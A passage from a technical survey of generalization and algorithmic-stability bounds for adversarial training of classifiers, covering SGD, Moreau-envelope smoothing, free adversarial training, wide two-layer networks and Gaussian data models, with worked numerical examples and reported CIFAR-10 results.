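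The loose step is the assumption that every kink can push the runs apart by the full $\tau\kappa$. In one dimension this cannot happen repeatedly. The runs in the example above went from $\pm0.001$ to $\mp0.009$, and the next step takes them back to $\pm0.001$. In higher dimensions the pushes can accumulate, but only at right angles. Xiao and colleagues prove that for a convex loss the inner product in step 1 is at least $(\|g - g'\|_2 - \kappa)^2/H$ whenever $\|g - g'\|_2$ exceeds $\kappa$. If $\tau \le 1/H$, the squared distance then grows by at most

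$$\tau^2\left[\|g - g'\|_2^2 - 2\big(\|g - g'\|_2 - \kappa\big)^2\right] \le 2\kappa^2\tau^2.$$

The bracket is largest when the gradients differ by $2\kappa$. (If they differ by less than $\kappa$, the growth is at most $\kappa^2\tau^2$.) Adding up the squares, as Bassily and colleagues do, and including the steps that use the replaced example gives

$$\beta \le L\left(\kappa\tau\sqrt{2T} + \frac{2LT\tau}{n}\right).$$

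Xiao and colleagues do not state this bound, but it follows from their lemma and matches the order of their lower bound on the distance. For a fixed total step length $T\tau$, the radius term is now proportional to $1/\sqrt T$, so smaller steps can make it arbitrarily small. The table gives sufficient sample sizes for $L = M = 1$, $T\tau = 10$ and a gap of 0.1. The last column uses 1,000 steps of size 0.01.

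| Radius $r$ | Radius term linear in $T$ | Radius term of order $\sqrt T$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 200 |
| 0.0025 | 400 | 205 |
| 0.004 | 1,000 | 208 |
| 0.005 | none | 210 |
| 0.05 | none | 362 |
| 0.1 | none | 1,895 |

The last column also diverges, at a radius of about 0.11, but with 10,000 steps of size 0.001 it would not diverge until 0.35. The published bound of Bassily and colleagues leads to the same conclusion without using the slack. With a million steps of size 0.00001, it requires 667 examples at every radius for which $L$ stays at 1. The divergence at 0.005 therefore comes from the analysis and the step size, not from the learning problem.

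The strongly convex case confirms this. If the adversarial loss curves upward at a rate of at least $\gamma$ in every direction, Xiao and colleagues bound the gap by $L\kappa/\gamma + 2L^2/(\gamma n)$ however long SGD runs. They conclude that robust overfitting disappears in this case but that a penalty proportional to the slack $\kappa$ remains. The exact minimiser of the same loss has no such penalty. The argument for regularised learning applies to it, because that argument used only strong convexity and the Lipschitz constant, and the resulting bound falls as $1/n$ at every perturbation radius.

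### One pass over fresh data

The excess robust risk can be bounded without a stability argument if SGD uses each training example only once. Each unused example is a fresh draw from the distribution, so the expected gradient of its adversarial loss is the gradient of the true robust risk at the current parameters. SGD therefore minimises the robust risk directly, and the analysis doesn't need to bound the training loss first. Let $w^*$ be the best parameter vector, at distance at most $D$ from the starting point.

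1. A step with gradient $g_t$ changes the squared distance to $w^*$ by $-2\tau\langle g_t, w_t - w^*\rangle + \tau^2\|g_t\|_2^2$, and the last term is at most $\tau^2L^2$.
2. By convexity, the expected inner product is at least the expected excess robust risk of $w_t$.
3. Summing over $n$ steps, and using the fact that a squared distance cannot be negative, shows that the average excess robust risk along the run is at most $D^2/(2n\tau) + L^2\tau/2$. By convexity again, the averaged parameters do at least as well.

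The best step size is $\tau = D/(L\sqrt n)$, which gives an expected excess robust risk of at most $DL/\sqrt n$. Hardt and colleagues state this classical result for ordinary losses. The proof does not use smoothness, so it applies to every convex adversarial loss if the attack finds the exact worst perturbation. The radius affects the bound only through the Lipschitz constant $L_r$.

With $D = L = 1$ and 100 examples, the recommended step size is 0.1. This gives $T\tau = 10$, as in the running example, and the expected excess robust risk is at most 0.1 at $r = 0.005$ and at any other radius where $L_r \le 1$. The bound of Xiao and colleagues for the final parameters of the same run allows a gap of 0.3. Both bounds can hold because the training loss of the learned parameters can be well below the best achievable risk, which makes the gap large even when the parameters are good. The bound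 of Wang and colleagues also covers a single pass, so its radius term remains even where the excess robust risk provably vanishes.

To reach an excess risk of 0.1 for the linear predictors with $B = 2$ and $W = 1$, one pass needs 400 examples without an adversary and 1,400 against an $\ell_\infty$ adversary of radius 8/255. Both are one eighth of the sample sizes from the first stability bound for regularised learning, so the ratio between them is still 3.5.

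This argument holds only for the first pass. From the second pass on, the parameters already depend on the examples, so the examples' gradients are no longer unbiased estimates of the gradient of the true risk. Overfitting in true risk is then possible for non-smooth convex losses in general. Amir, Koren and Livni (2021) constructed problems where full-batch gradient descent overfits in this way, and work from 2025 did the same for multi-pass SGD. Those results concern arbitrary Lipschitz losses. For an adversarial loss with a small slack, the $\sqrt T$ bound limits the overfitting, and smaller steps reduce it further.

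### Non-convex losses and experiments at several radii

Neither convexity nor the single-pass argument applies to neural networks. Without convexity, a gradient step can multiply the distance between two runs by up to $1 + \tau H$, even when both runs use the same example. Hardt and colleagues bound this growth by using step sizes that shrink as $1/t$ and by observing that the two runs are identical until SGD first uses the replaced example, which usually takes many steps.

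Xiao and colleagues extend the argument to approximately smooth losses. For losses between 0 and 1 and step sizes of at most $1/(Ht)$, their main theorem bounds the gap by roughly $L\kappa T/H$ when $n$ is large. With $L = H = 1$ and $\kappa = 0.01$, this exceeds 1 after 100 steps. A sharper version in their appendix makes better use of the wait for the replaced example and gives

$$\frac{2}{n-1}\sqrt{\frac{(2L^2 + L\kappa n)\,T}{H}}$$

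as long as $T$ is not too large. After ten passes over 50,000 examples, one example at a time, this is 0.63 with the same constants, compared with 0.04 without an adversary. For a fixed number of passes, more data barely lower the figure of 0.63, because $T$ grows with $n$. The guarantee for fitting the training data suffers too. On an approximately smooth non-convex loss, Xiao and colleagues can show only that SGD reaches a point where the gradient is small up to a remainder that grows with the slack.

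Their experiments trained residual networks with PGD on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, at $\ell_\infty$ radii of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 on the 0–255 pixel scale. The learning rate dropped tenfold after 100 epochs and again after 150. Robust test accuracy began to fall at around epoch 100, while robust training accuracy kept rising. The same pattern appeared when they trained an already robust ImageNet model for 50 more epochs.

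Xiao and colleagues also trained with a fixed learning rate of 0.01 to match the theory more closely. Robust test accuracy fell faster at larger radii. At a radius of 2 it fell almost in proportion to the number of steps, and at large radii it fell more nearly in proportion to the square root of that number. They noted that these two rates correspond to their upper and lower bounds and left the relation between them open.

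The $\sqrt T$ bound for convex losses suggests an answer, because it contains a term proportional to $T$ that does not depend on the radius and another proportional to $\kappa\sqrt T$. Over a long run, the first term dominates at small radii and the second at large radii. Since the networks' losses are not convex, the resemblance between the bound and their behavior may be a coincidence.

These experiments test the direction of the theory's predictions but not the size of its bounds. Xiao and colleagues did not estimate $L$ or $M$ for their networks, and they reported no error bars. Their theory also assumes smooth networks, while common networks have kinks of their own. If we set $L = M = 1$ and assume batches of 128 images, 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 at the fixed learning rate give $T\tau \approx 780$. At a radius of 2/255, the radius term of the convex bound is then about 12, although robust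 error cannot exceed 1. Xiao and colleagues varied the radius and the training time but not the number of training images, so their results cannot show whether more data would close the gap.

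## Bounds that shrink with the sample despite the perturbation

The 2022 bound of Xiao and colleagues on the robust gap contains a radius term, $L\kappa T\tau$, that does not shrink as the sample grows, because the proof allows the worst perturbation to jump by up to $2r$ at every training step. Later work removes this term either by measuring how far the attack actually moves or by changing the training algorithm so that the jumps no longer accumulate. Both approaches give bounds of order $1/n$, but each requires an assumption about the attack, the optimiser or the network, and few of these assumptions hold for networks trained in practice.

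### How far the attack moves when the parameters move

Tian and Mao (2025), in *Algorithmic Stability Based Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Training*, treat an attack as a map $J$. Given an example and the current parameters, it returns a perturbed input $J(x; y, w)$ in the $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius $r$ around $x$. The $c$-expansiveness of the attack is

$$q_c(J) = \sup_{(x,y)}\;\sup_{\|w-w'\|_2 > c}\frac{\|J(x;y,w) - J(x;y,w')\|_2}{\|w-w'\|_2}.$$

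At $c = 0$, $q_c$ is the Lipschitz constant of the attack with respect to the parameters. Taking $c > 0$ excludes pairs of parameter settings that are very close together, which keeps the ratio finite even if the attack is discontinuous. Two points in the same $\ell_\infty$ ball are at most $2r\sqrt d$ apart in Euclidean distance, so $q_c$ is at most $2r\sqrt d/c$.

For the one-weight linear loss $-ywx$, the worst perturbed input is $x - y\,r\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$. It jumps by $2r$ as $w$ passes zero, so $q_0$ is infinite and $q_c = 2r/c$. If we replace the sign with $\tanh(\gamma w)$, which rises smoothly from $-1$ to $1$, the perturbed input changes by at most $r\gamma$ per unit change in $w$. With $r = 0.1$, $r\gamma$ is 1 for $\gamma = 10$ and 10,000 for $\gamma = 100{,}000$.

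Tian and Mao keep the attack used in training, $\pi$, separate from the attack used to score the model, $J$. Let $\Delta$ be the argument stability, averaged over the algorithm's random choices, and let $L_x$ be the most the loss can change per unit change in the input. The stability constant for the loss under attack $J$ is at most

$$\big(L + q_c(J)L_x\big)\Delta + L_x\cdot 2r\sqrt d\cdot P_c,$$

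where $P_c$ is the probability that the two runs end less than $c$ apart. If they end further apart, the expansiveness limits how far the perturbed input moves. If they end closer together, the proof uses only the fact that both perturbed inputs lie in the same ball.

The remaining task is to bound $\Delta$. Suppose both runs use the same example at some step. Their gradients differ by at most $H$ times the distance between the parameters, plus $M$ times the distance between the perturbed inputs, which is at most $q_c(\pi)$ times the distance between the parameters. Including the $1/n$ chance of picking the replaced example, the expected distance $D_t$ after $t$ steps satisfies

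$$D_{t+1} \le \big(1 + H\tau + Mq_c(\pi)\tau\big)D_t + \frac{2L\tau}{n}.$$

In the 2022 analysis, the perturbation added a fixed amount to the distance at every step. Here it multiplies a distance that is zero until SGD first picks the replaced example, so the whole bound is proportional to $1/n$. For step sizes of at most $1/H$, Tian and Mao obtain

$$\Delta \le \frac{2L}{nH}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\left(2 + \frac{Mq_c(\pi)}{H}\right)^t.$$

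Their main theorem substitutes this into the previous bound. If the scoring attack has a finite Lipschitz constant, one can set $c = 0$ in the resulting bound. Then $P_c$ is zero, and the bound falls as $1/n$ for a fixed number of steps.

The paper also claims a vanishing bound for attacks without a Lipschitz constant, provided that the mean squared distance between the two runs falls faster than $1/n^2$. The proof sets $c$ to the mean distance minus a quantity that shrinks more slowly than the root mean square distance. The mean cannot exceed the root mean square, so $c$ is negative for large $n$ and the proof fails.

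### Why the sign function leaves a term behind

The sign function in standard PGD jumps at zero, so $q_0$ is infinite and the bound needs a positive $c$. But as $n$ grows, the two runs usually end closer together than any fixed $c$, and $P_c$ approaches 1. For this attack, Tian and Mao prove that if the runs never end more than $D_{\max}$ apart, the gap is eventually below

$$\left(1 - \frac{\Delta}{D_{\max}}\right)L_x\cdot 2r\sqrt d$$

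plus an arbitrarily small constant. As $\Delta$ goes to zero, this tends to $2L_xr\sqrt d$, or about $3.5L_x$ for CIFAR-10 at $r = 8/255$. That is the change in loss if the attack moved from one corner of the cube to the opposite corner, so the bound is as loose as the geometry allows. Tian and Mao say that the true gap may still vanish.

The leftover term concerns the loss under one particular attack, not the adversarial loss. PGD can perturb two nearly identical models very differently, and one perturbation may be much less harmful than the other. The true adversarial loss takes the maximum over the same ball for both models. Since two maxima differ by at most the largest difference between the functions, the stability constant is at most $L\Delta$, even if the worst perturbations are far apart. When the robust generalisation gap is defined with the true maximum, only the expansiveness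 of the training attack matters.

### Training with a smoother attack

Tian and Mao tested the role of the sign function by training networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN with three versions of PGD. One used the gradient's sign, one used $\tanh(\gamma g)$ of each gradient coordinate $g$, with $\gamma$ between 1 and 100,000, and one used the gradient itself. On CIFAR-10, the attack had radius 8/255 and took 10 steps of size 2/255.

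Lowering $\gamma$ reduced the gap in the ordinary error and in the errors against the tanh attack and sign-based PGD. At $\gamma = 100{,}000$, the test error against the training attack began to rise after the first drop in the learning rate, at epoch 100, while the training error kept falling. This did not happen at $\gamma = 10$. Tian and Mao plot the tanh results but give no numerical gaps for them.

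The networks trained with the smoother attacks remained vulnerable to sign-based PGD, even on their own training images, so the sign version was the stronger attack. A network can have a small gap between training and test error against this attack because both errors are high.

The difference in strength makes the experiment hard to interpret. Suppose the input gradient has length 0.1, spread evenly over 3,072 coordinates. Each coordinate is then about 0.0018, and with $\gamma = 10$ the tanh attack moves it by only 1.8% of a full step. Ten steps add up to about 0.36/255 of the allowed 8/255. Training against such an attack is close to ordinary training, which usually has a smaller gap anyway. A cleaner test would compare a smooth attack and a sign-based attack that raise the training loss by the same amount.

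Another experiment varied the norm used in each attack step, which maximised a linear approximation of the loss over a small $\ell_s$ ball. With $s = \infty$ this is sign-based PGD, with $s = 2$ it follows the normalised gradient, and with $s = 1$ it changes only the coordinate with the largest gradient. The gap tended to grow with $s$ and exceeded 30 percentage points for nearly all $s \ge 1.3$. Tian and Mao attribute this growth to the Lipschitz constant of the step direction. They prove that this constant is at least $1/(g_0d^{1/s})$ on the set of gradients whose coordinates all have size at least $g_0$. The lower bound increases by a factor of $d = 3{,}072$ between $s = 1$ and $s = \infty$.

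However, they also scaled the steps so that all the balls had the same volume, which made the step for $s = 1$ about 1,130 times as long as the step for $s = \infty$. Expansiveness depends on the product of the step length and the Lipschitz constant, and the lower bound on this product rises only by a factor of about 2.7. Attack strength is again another possible explanation, because ten steps with $s = 1$, starting from the clean image, can change at most ten of the 3,072 coordinates.

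### The size of the constant

The bound on $\Delta$ contains a sum of powers whose base is at least 2, even without an adversary. After 20 training steps, the sum is at least $2^{21} - 1$, or about two million. With $L = H = 1$ and 50,000 examples, this makes the bound on the distance 84. One pass over CIFAR-10 in batches of 128 takes 391 steps, which raises the sum to about $10^{118}$. Each further step doubles the sample size needed to keep the bound the same. The bound shrinks as $1/n$ only if $T$ stays fixed. For a fixed number of passes over the data, $T$ grows in proportion to $n$, and the bound grows exponentially.

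Part of this growth comes from replacing every step size with its largest permitted value, $1/H$. The recursion for $D_t$ keeps the actual step size, and solving it gives

$$\Delta \le \frac{2L}{n(H + Mq)}\left(e^{(H+Mq)T\tau} - 1\right), \qquad q = q_c(\pi).$$

The growth now depends on the total step length $T\tau$. For $T\tau = 10$, $L = H = 1$ and a gap of 0.1 in the true adversarial loss, this still requires 440,000 examples when $q = 0$.

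For convex losses, $H$ drops out of the growth rate, because a gradient step at a fixed input does not push the runs apart. With $M = 1$, the same target then requires 200 examples at $q = 0$, 344 at $q = 0.1$ and 440,000 at $q = 1$. In the one-weight example at $r = 0.1$, $q = 0.1$ corresponds to $\gamma = 1$ and $q = 1$ to $\gamma = 10$. At that radius, with steps of size 0.01, the $\sqrt T$ bound for SGD required 1,895 examples and assumed no limit on expansiveness, so the new bound is better only for very smooth attacks. If the loss is also strongly convex with constant $\mu$ and $q < \mu/(2M)$, Tian and Mao prove that $\Delta \le 4L/(n(\mu - 2Mq))$ however long training lasts.

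The choice of $c$ poses a further difficulty for an attack that jumps. The proof sets $c$ to the smallest nonzero distance between the two runs at any step. This distance depends on the samples, and the proof gives no positive lower bound that holds for all of them. With sign-based PGD on CIFAR-10 and $c = 0.01$, the limit on $q_c(\pi)$ is 348. Tian and Mao acknowledge that an upper bound may not explain poor generalisation, although they think their experiments support it.

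### Smoothing the training objective

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond*, leave the attack alone and change the optimiser. Their method keeps two copies of the parameters, $w$ and $u$, and ties them together with a quadratic penalty of strength $p$:

$$\min_u\,\min_w\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell_r(w; z_i) + \frac p2\|w - u\|_2^2.$$

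This problem has the same solutions as minimising the empirical robust risk, because setting $u = w$ removes the penalty. The inner minimum, as a function of $u$, is called the Moreau envelope. We write it as $V_S(u)$ and the inner minimiser as $w_S(u)$. For a convex loss, the stability argument is as follows.

1. The penalty makes the inner problem strongly convex, even if the adversarial loss has kinks. By the argument for regularised learning, replacing one example moves $w_S(u)$ by at most $2L/(pn)$.
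2. The envelope is convex and smooth. Its gradient is $p(u - w_S(u))$, which changes by at most $p$ per unit change in $u$. For the one-weight loss $r|w|$, the envelope replaces the kink with the parabola $pu^2/2$ for $|u| \le r/p$.
3. The outer step moves $u$ part of the way towards $w_S(u)$, by $\alpha p(w_S(u) - u)$ with $\alpha \le 1/p$. This is a gradient step on a smooth convex function, so it cannot push two runs on the same sample apart. If the samples differ in one example, the two gradients at the same $u$ differ by at most $p\cdot 2L/(pn) = 2L/n$.
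4. The distance between the runs therefore grows by at most $2L\alpha/n$ per outer step. After $T$ steps, the robust gap is at most $2L^2T\alpha/n$.

This bound has the same form as the one Hardt and colleagues proved for smooth losses, and it contains no radius term. The method smooths the average loss, which matters because smoothing each example's loss separately would require a copy of the network for every example, and the known analysis of that approach needs about $n^{4.5}$ steps.

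In practice, the learner solves the inner problem only approximately. If its answer lies within $e$ of the minimiser, the bound becomes

$$L\left(\frac{2L}{n} + 2pe\right)T\alpha,$$

so the $1/n$ rate requires $e$ to be of order $1/(pn)$. After $N$ steps of SGD on the inner problem, the expected error is at most $(L + pD)/(p\sqrt N)$, where $D$ is the diameter of the parameter set. About $n^2$ inner steps are therefore needed. (The main text of the paper gives a faster rate of $1/N$, but the appendix derives $1/\sqrt N$ for the distance.) For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, $n^2$ steps amount to 50,000 passes over the data for each outer step.

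Xiao and colleagues suggest one pass per outer step for practical use. The same formula then gives an error term of order $1/\sqrt n$, which still vanishes as $n$ grows. With $L = 1$, $T\alpha = 10$ and small $pD$, reaching a gap of 0.1 takes about 40,000 examples, compared with 200 when the inner problem is solved exactly. Both figures hold at any radius where $L$ stays at 1.

For convex losses, exact regularised minimisers and SGD with small enough steps already had vanishing bounds. The new result concerns non-convex losses. If the ordinary loss is $H$-smooth, adding $H\|w\|_2^2/2$ makes it convex, and taking the maximum over perturbations preserves this property, called weak convexity. For $p > H$ the inner problem is still strongly convex, and replacing an example moves its minimiser by at most $2L/((p - H)n)$. The outer problem is smooth but no longer convex. With outer steps that shrink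 as $1/t$, the gap is of order

$$\frac{L^2T^a}{\min(H,\, p - H)\,n}$$

for some exponent $a < 1$, again provided that the inner solution is accurate to order $1/n$. Here $T$ counts outer steps. If each takes a fixed number of passes, $T$ need not grow with the sample.

The theorem does not cover networks with ReLU activations, which are not differentiable at some parameter values even without an adversary. Xiao and colleagues also acknowledge a gap between weak convexity and the training of deep networks.

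### Experiments with the Moreau envelope

In a toy problem with the loss $\|w - z\|_1$ and ten-dimensional Gaussian data, Xiao and colleagues varied the sample size from 10 to 100,000. The gap went to zero with the envelope method but not with ordinary SGD. They then trained networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN against $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of radius 8/255. Robust test accuracy began to fall around epoch 100 with SGD, but not with the envelope method.

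The table gives robust test accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10 against AutoAttack, a standard collection of four attacks. TRADES is a training loss that adds to the ordinary loss a penalty for changes in the prediction under perturbation. The extra data are unlabelled images to which a model has assigned labels.

| Training loss | Extra data | SGD | Moreau envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial loss | no | 50.80 | 51.66 |
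| Adversarial loss | yes | 58.41 | 59.14 |
| TRADES | no | 51.91 | 55.23 |
| TRADES | yes | 59.45 | 62.76 |

The envelope method adds less than one point with the adversarial loss and 3.3 points with TRADES. Extra data add about 7.5 points in every case. Xiao and colleagues interpret the nearly additive gains as evidence that the envelope method reduces the radius term of the bound and extra data reduce the term that falls with $n$.

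Their tests of individual settings suggest that weight averaging is a simpler explanation. The outer step makes $u$ a running average of the inner solutions, and at $p = 0$ the method reduces to stochastic weight averaging, a common technique that averages the parameters visited during training. With TRADES, $p = 0$ gave a robust accuracy of 63.17%, and values of $p$ from $10^{-5}$ to $10^5$ gave between 62.40% and 63.86%, with no clear trend. By contrast, raising the weight on the previous average from 0 to 0.995 increased the accuracy from 56.86% to 63.17%.

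The benefit therefore seems to come from averaging. The penalty that makes the inner problem stable has little visible effect, and neither is the threshold $p > H$ that the theorem requires visible. In the 2022 analysis by Xiao and colleagues, averaging halved the stability bound for SGD but did not remove its radius term. So the theory does not yet explain why plain averaging works almost as well as the envelope method.

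### Adding noise to avoid the kinks

Xing, Song and Cheng (2021), who applied the non-smooth SGD bound to adversarial training, also proposed injecting random noise during training. The noise makes the training path unlikely to meet a point where the adversarial loss is not differentiable.

A version of the one-weight example shows how this can restore the $1/n$ rate. Suppose each step evaluates the gradient at the current weight plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, with the same noise in both runs. The two noisy weights fall on opposite sides of zero with probability at most $0.4|w - w'|/\sigma$. The kink pushes the runs apart only when this happens, and by at most $2r\tau$. On average, the kink therefore multiplies the distance by at most $1 + 0.8r\tau/\sigma$ per step instead of adding a fixed amount.

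Over a whole run, the resulting factor is at most $e^{0.8rT\tau/\sigma}$. With $r = 0.1$ and $T\tau = 10$, that is about 3,000 for $\sigma = 0.1$ and 2.2 for $\sigma = 1$. To keep this factor small, the noise has to be about as large as $rT\tau$, the total distance the perturbation term could move the weight during training. The noise also makes SGD minimise a blurred version of the loss, which at $\sigma = 1$ is up to 0.08 higher than the original.

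The rate depends on the two runs rarely being on opposite sides of a kink. This is plausible for a linear classifier under an $\ell_2$ attack, where the norm term has a single kink at $w = 0$. Under an $\ell_\infty$ attack, there is a kink wherever a coordinate of $w$ crosses zero. In a deep network, the worst perturbation can switch between distant points at many parameter settings, so the noise might have to be much larger. The one-weight calculation does not bound the resulting loss of accuracy.

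### Free adversarial training

Free adversarial training saves computation by using each gradient calculation twice. For each batch, it starts from a new random perturbation and makes $m$ joint updates, each of which changes the parameters to lower the loss and the perturbation to raise it.

Cheng, Fu and Farnia (2024), in *Stability and Generalization in Free Adversarial Training*, compare the free method's stability with that of ordinary adversarial training for non-convex losses and $\ell_2$ attacks. Assume that the loss is $H$-smooth jointly in the parameters and the perturbation. For ordinary adversarial training with the exact worst perturbation and step sizes of at most $\tau_1/t$, their bound on the gap is of order $(T/n)^{\theta/(\theta+1)}$, where $\theta = H\tau_1$. This does not vanish if the number of training steps grows at least as fast as $n$. For the free method, the order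 is

$$\frac{T^{\theta_F/(\theta_F+1)}}{n}, \qquad \theta_F = H\tau_1\left(1 + \frac{H\tau_1}{m} + \psi Hs\right)^{m-1},$$

where $s$ is the length of one perturbation step. The rate is $1/n$ for fixed $T$, but only $n^{-1/(\theta_F+1)}$ if $T$ grows in proportion to $n$.

The constant $\psi$ comes from an additional assumption that the gradient of the loss with respect to the perturbation always has length at least $1/\psi$. The attack follows the normalised gradient, whose direction can change abruptly only when the gradient is close to zero. Both runs start from the same random perturbation, so under this assumption their perturbations separate only in proportion to the distance between their parameters. In Tian and Mao's terms, the training attack has finite expansiveness.

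This mechanism does not require joint updates. Cheng and colleagues prove a similar bound for fast adversarial training, which takes one perturbation step before each parameter update, with $\theta = H\tau_1(1 + \psi Hs)$. With $K$ perturbation steps before each update, the same argument gives $H\tau_1(1 + \psi Hs)^K$. PGD training with normalised $\ell_2$ steps therefore also has a $1/n$ bound for fixed $T$. The free method's theoretical advantage comes from comparing a gradient-based attack with an exact maximum that may jump.

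Cheng and colleagues measured the gradient length during free training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and found that it stayed above about 0.001. This supports the assumption with $\psi \approx 1{,}000$, but that value makes the bound too large to be useful. With $H = \tau_1 = 1$, $m = 4$ and a perturbation step equal to the $\ell_2$ radius of 128/255, $\theta_F$ is about 127 million. The bound is then almost exactly the number of passes over the data, about 50 in their experiments, while the gap it bounds cannot exceed 1. An $\ell_\infty$ attack follows the sign of the gradient, which jumps whenever a coordinate changes sign, so the theorem does not apply to it, however long the gradient is.

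The measured gaps were nevertheless much smaller for the free method. The table shows the robust accuracy, in percent, of an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 under PGD attack. All methods made a similar number of parameter updates.

| Training method | $\ell_2$ train | $\ell_2$ test | $\ell_2$ gap | $\ell_\infty$ train | $\ell_\infty$ test | $\ell_\infty$ gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 100.0 | 65.6 | 34.4 | 95.1 | 43.7 | 51.4 |
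| Fast (one step) | 89.7 | 59.7 | 30.0 | 81.4 | 38.9 | 42.5 |
| Free, $m = 2$ | 89.5 | 62.1 | 27.4 | 37.9 | 28.2 | 9.7 |
| Free, $m = 4$ | 86.4 | 66.0 | 20.4 | 63.7 | 46.3 | 17.4 |
| Free, $m = 8$ | 74.3 | 65.4 | 8.9 | 55.6 | 48.2 | 7.4 |

Most of the reduction in the generalization gap comes from lower training accuracy. Against the $\ell_\infty$ attack, moving from PGD to the free method with $m = 4$ lowers robust training accuracy by 31 points and raises robust test accuracy by less than 3. With $m = 2$ the gap is only 9.7 points, but the test accuracy is the lowest in the column. The free method also made fewer passes over the data, 50 with $m = 4$ compared with 200 for PGD, so its networks had less opportunity to fit the training images. The theory gives comparable bounds for the fast and free methods, but the fast method's gap was much closer to PGD's.

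The improvement in test accuracy does not seem to be an artefact of the PGD evaluation, because the free method also did better against attacks that don't use the model's gradients. But the size of the effect varied. On Tiny-ImageNet, against an $\ell_\infty$ attack of radius 4/255, the gap was 86.1 points for PGD and 85.3 for the free method with $m = 4$. It fell to 22.7 only with $m = 10$, and test accuracy rose from 13.9% to 16.8%.

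Cheng and colleagues also tried joint updates with the TRADES loss. On CIFAR-10 with $\ell_2$ attacks, the gap fell from 32.8 to 15.2 points and test accuracy rose from 66.3% to 68.2%. With $\ell_\infty$ attacks, the gap fell from 35.3 to 11.4 points, but test accuracy also fell, from 50.4% to 49.8%.

Cheng and colleagues tested the effect of sample size by training on between 10,000 and 50,000 CIFAR-10 images with a fixed number of steps. The generalization gap fell faster as $n$ grew for the free method than for PGD. This agrees with the direction of their bounds but does not confirm the rate, because the constants make the bounds far larger than any possible gap.

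### Very wide two-layer networks

The general non-convex bounds are very weak because each step can multiply the distance between two runs. *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Training for Shallow Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wang and Arora, 2024) shows that this growth stays limited when the network is very wide. The network has one layer of $m$ hidden units with a smooth activation function. Training changes only the weights into these units, and the output weights stay fixed at size $1/\sqrt m$.

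Let $H$ now be the smoothness constant of the activation and let inputs have length at most $B$. The robust logistic loss is then weakly convex with constant $HB^2/\sqrt m$, so it becomes nearly convex as the width grows. Over $T$ gradient steps, the remaining non-convexity can multiply the distance between two runs by at most about $e^{T\tau HB^2/\sqrt m}$. This factor is no more than $e$ if

$$m \ge H^2B^4(T\tau)^2,$$

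which is essentially the width condition in the theorem. Under it, the argument stability of full-batch adversarial training is of order

$$B\left(\tau\sqrt T + \frac{T\tau}{n}\right) + \sqrt{eT\tau},$$

where $e$ in the last term is how far the attack may fall short of the largest loss. The first two terms have the same form as the non-smooth convex bound of Bassily and colleagues. The radius does not appear, and the result covers any set of perturbations within the bounded input space.

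The $\tau\sqrt T$ term does not depend on $n$, and Zhang and colleagues remove it with the Moreau envelope. If the learner solves the inner problem exactly, the distance is of order $BT\tau/n$. They can use constant step sizes because they exploit the structure of the wide network, whereas the general theorem for weakly convex losses needed steps that shrink as $1/t$.

The required width depends strongly on the length of training and the scale of the inputs. With $H = B = 1$, a total step length of 10 requires 100 hidden units, while 780, the estimate for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 with SGD, requires about 608,000. Using raw images with $B = \sqrt d$ would multiply either width by $d^2$, or about 9.4 million. Zhang and colleagues suggest reading the condition as a limit on training time for a given width. This is consistent with the practice of stopping adversarial training early, but it does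 not show that the best stopping time for a real network falls within this limit.

The attack must also be accurate. Ignoring constants, when $T\tau = 10$, the loss it reaches must be within about $10^{-5}$ of the maximum to bring the last term down to 0.01. PGD is not guaranteed to get that close for a neural network.

Stability also leads to a bound on the robust loss itself. With step sizes of order $1/(B^2\sqrt T)$, width of at least order $T$, and $T$ at most of order $n^2$, the best of the $T$ iterates has an expected robust loss of at most

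$$1.1\,R_r(W) + O\!\left(\frac{B^2\|W - W_0\|_F^2 + 1}{\sqrt T}\right)$$

for every comparison network $W$, where $W_0$ is the starting point and the norm is the Euclidean length of all the weights together. The attack's shortfall must also be at most of order $1/\sqrt T$. Taking $T$ of order $n^2$ makes the second term of order $1/n$. For 50,000 images, that means about 2.5 billion full-batch steps and 2.5 billion hidden units, up to constants.

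Because of the factor of 1.1, if the best network near the starting point has a robust loss of 0.5, the bound stays above 0.55 for every sample size. The bound guarantees a robust loss of order $1/n$ only when the starting point is close to a network whose robust loss is almost zero. Zhang and colleagues suggest starting from a pre-trained model, but the theorem gives no way to find one with such a network nearby and does not guarantee that one exists at the chosen radius.

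## Data distributions for which the cost is known

Almost every bound so far gives a number of examples that is enough for some algorithm. To show that a learner *needs* extra examples, one has to make assumptions about the data. A learner that already knew the distribution could return the best classifier without seeing any examples, so a lower bound must assume that part of the distribution is unknown to the learner. The usual approach is to fix the shape of the distribution and leave a parameter unknown, such as the position of the class centres. One can then calculate how much information $n$ examples contain about that parameter, which limits what any algorithm can learn from them, whether or not it is stable.

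### When one example is enough

In the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues, an input with label $y$ equals $y\mu$ plus independent normal noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $d$ coordinates. The centre $\mu$ has length $\sqrt d$, so its coordinates are typically about 1 in size. The standard deviation $\sigma = c_1 d^{1/4}$ is much larger than the signal in any one coordinate when $d$ is large.

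Suppose the learner is given one example and sets $\hat w = yx$, which is $\mu$ plus noise. On a new example, the margin has a mean of about $d$ and a standard deviation of about $\sigma^2\sqrt d$. The ratio of mean to standard deviation is therefore about $\sqrt d/\sigma^2$, which stays constant when $\sigma$ grows as $d^{1/4}$. At $d = 10{,}000$, the ordinary error is 1% when $\sigma$ is about 6.5.

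An $\ell_\infty$ adversary subtracts $r\|\hat w\|_1$ from the margin, and the noise in $\hat w$ increases this norm. If every coordinate of $\mu$ is $+1$ or $-1$, the noise raises the average absolute value of the coordinates of $\hat w$ from 1 to about 5.3. At $r = \frac14$, the adversary can therefore subtract about 13,200 from a mean margin of 10,000. The classifier mislabels 1% of ordinary inputs, but its robust error is about 77%.

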